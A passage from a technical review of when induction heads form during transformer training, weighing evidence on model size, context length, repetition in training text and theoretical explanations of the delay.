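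The exponents also depend on the measure used to date the change. When Aoyama and colleagues used accuracy at completing repeated sequences, the token count grew only as $B^{0.41}C^{0.20}$.

### The effect of model size

To test for an effect of size, Aoyama and colleagues added the logarithm of the parameter count to the regression. Its coefficient was −0.003, with a standard error of 0.063 and a p-value of 0.97. Including size also did not improve predictions for models left out of the fit.

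Model size could still have an effect, because the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.130 to 0.125. With a tenfold increase in parameters, induction heads could form up to 26% earlier or 33% later. With a hundredfold increase, the shift could be nearly twofold in either direction. The checkpoint spacing in Anthropic's and Pythia's models limits the effect about as tightly.

Dating the change by how highly the model ranks the correct token gives a less reassuring result. The coefficient is 0.13, which would mean that larger models change later, but it isn't statistically significant (p = 0.19). The interval extends to 0.33, so it doesn't rule out the date doubling with each tenfold increase in size.

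The models that Aoyama and colleagues trained give the cleaner comparison. They all had the same peak learning rate, unlike the Pythia models, but they cover only a sevenfold range of sizes. Every model above 350 million parameters is a Pythia model, and the Pythia models all used the same batch size and context length. The Pythia models also trained on different, more repetitive text. If the formula is slightly off at Pythia's settings, the error could hide a real effect of size or create a false one.

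The paper states that the formula holds over more than three orders of magnitude in model size, but 50 million to 6.9 billion is only about a 140-fold range. (Leaving out embeddings, which make up most of the smallest model, the range is roughly 450-fold.)

### Repetition in the training text

Longer contexts contain more repeated word pairs, which could partly explain why they reduce the number of updates. Aoyama and colleagues tested this by keeping the batch size and context length fixed and choosing natural passages with more or less repetition. With more repetition, the prefix-matching score rose more steeply and ended higher. The rise also tended to start earlier (a rank correlation of −0.64), but there were too few models to rule out chance (p = 0.12).

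Too little repetition prevents induction heads from forming, at least within a billion tokens. Models with context lengths of 4, 8 and 16 never formed them, and more than 95% of their training sequences contained no repeated pair.

Aoyama and colleagues looked for the minimum conditions for induction heads to form in 60 models trained on generated text. They controlled how often a token recurred within a sequence and how reliably the same token followed it each time. Reliability mattered more than twice as much as frequency. When reliability was only 10%, induction heads never formed, however often tokens recurred.

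This minimum doesn't carry over directly to natural text. Models trained on 64-token passages of the web text form induction heads, even though reliability in those passages averages only about 7%. A likely reason is that repetition in natural text is uneven. Names and set phrases repeat very reliably and most other words don't, whereas every token in the generated text had the same rate.

### Why longer contexts can also delay learning

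Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, found that longer contexts make induction heads take more updates to form. They trained four-layer transformers on sequences such as "YI AX UR ZY CA Z", where the correct answer is "Y" because "Y" followed "Z" earlier. They counted the updates until a model reached 5% accuracy:

$$U = 0.55\,N_{\text{tokens}}^{0.79}\,N_{\text{pairs}}^{2.25}$$

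Here $N_{\text{tokens}}$ is the vocabulary size and $N_{\text{pairs}}$ is the number of pairs in the sequence. Doubling the number of pairs multiplies the number of updates by nearly five. The proposed explanation is that an untrained head spreads its attention almost evenly, so the relevant token receives a smaller share in a longer sequence. The token then has less influence on the prediction, and the model learns to attend to it more slowly. Repeating the relevant pair within the sequence counteracted this and made learning up to four times faster.

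Aoyama and colleagues reply that in language modelling, a longer context provides more tokens per update and more repeated pairs, but also makes the right token harder to find. The recall task mainly isolates the last effect, because each sequence contains only one question, however long it is. A language model is trained to predict at every position, so a longer sequence gives it more to learn from. The two results also conflict only when time is measured in updates. When it is measured in tokens, longer contexts delay induction heads in both.

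The third effect may eventually outweigh the others in language models too. When Aoyama and colleagues fixed the batch size at 128 and raised the context length from 64 to 4,096, induction heads seemed to form later again at the longest contexts. They aren't sure that this reversal is systematic, or that harder retrieval causes it.

### Applying the formula to the 2022 models

Applying Aoyama and colleagues' formula to Anthropic's settings (128 sequences of 8,192 tokens per update), which they don't do themselves, gives about 360 updates, or 0.4 billion tokens. Even the earlier of the two windows that Olsson and colleagues report, 1 to 3 billion tokens, starts at more than two and a half times that many tokens.

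The context length is probably a large part of the reason. Anthropic's models used a context four times as long as the longest in the fitted data, where the benefit of longer contexts was already levelling off. In the seed runs, models with a batch size of 128 and a context length of 1,024 needed about 970 updates. If a longer context made no further difference, Anthropic's models would need the same number, which is 1.0 billion tokens at their settings, right at the start of the window.

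Warm-up could account for a similar delay. The small Anthropic models were about a quarter of the way through warm-up at 0.4 billion tokens, while Aoyama and colleagues used the first 1% of training for warm-up. If the learning rate rose linearly and the timing of the phase change depends on the cumulative learning rate, the formula's 0.4 billion tokens would become about 1.1 billion. Combining this adjustment with the 970 updates gives about 1.8 billion, near the middle of the window. This rough calculation shows that the gap could exist without an effect of model size.

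The rule used to date the change probably matters less. A first bend is fairly compared with the start of the 2022 window, which already gives the smaller gap. Still, different methods can give very different dates. For the two-layer models with a batch size of 4, the formula gives 19 million tokens, while Aoyama and Wilcox dated the change to 64 million using a threshold and checkpoints at doubling intervals.

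A larger vocabulary is unlikely to explain much. If the exponent of 0.79 from the recall task applied to language models, Anthropic's vocabulary would have to be about 175,000 tokens to explain the gap to the start of the window, compared with 50,257 in the models that most of the formula is based on.

### Theories of what sets the date

Theoretical work on small models suggests why induction heads form only after a delay, and why that delay depends on context length. In *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning*, Reddy (2023) trained two-layer models to label an item using labelled examples earlier in the sequence. Accuracy rose slowly as the models learned to guess one of the labels they had just seen, then jumped when an induction head formed. Reddy attributes the jump to three nested steps that the model learns one after another.

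Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, derived how long this takes in a simplified two-layer model. With *N* labelled examples in the context, the model learns in this order:

1. It learns to output whatever the second layer retrieves, in a time proportional to *N*. Untrained attention returns an average over the context, so the correct label makes up only about 1/*N* of it.
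2. The second layer learns to attend to the correct label. It relies on a faint signal from the untrained first layer, so this takes a time proportional to *N*².
3. The first layer learns to attend to the preceding token. This happens quickly, because the other two steps are already in place.

A proof by Muşat and colleagues comes closest to explaining why a model's width might not matter. It shows that the weights can change in only 19 independent ways during training, however long the model's vectors are. In their experiments, an induction head needed only three of these. The time to form one therefore depends on the number of examples and not on the width.

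But the proof assumes two layers with one head each, weights that start at zero, and updates computed from the entire data distribution, so it can't address depth, the number of heads or batch size. The order of learning also differs from that in Pythia, where Li observed that attention to the previous token developed first. This attention may help predict ordinary text even without an induction head, but it doesn't help in the simplified task.

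Experiments on how the number of heads affects timing have produced conflicting results. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer model with eight heads in its second layer, then repeated the training with only one of those heads active. Each head could learn the task alone, but the phase change came later than in the full model. This suggests that larger models, which have more heads, should form induction heads sooner.

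Zucchet and colleagues found a slight effect in the other direction on a simpler task, where the model only has to find one marked token. Doubling the number of layers lengthened the wait by about 4%, and doubling the number of heads, which also widened the model, lengthened it by about 12%. They didn't adjust the learning rate for each size, which could explain some of the delay.

These opposing effects might roughly cancel out in language models, but neither experiment tests this. None of the theories explains why making a real language model both deeper and wider would leave the timing of the phase change unchanged.
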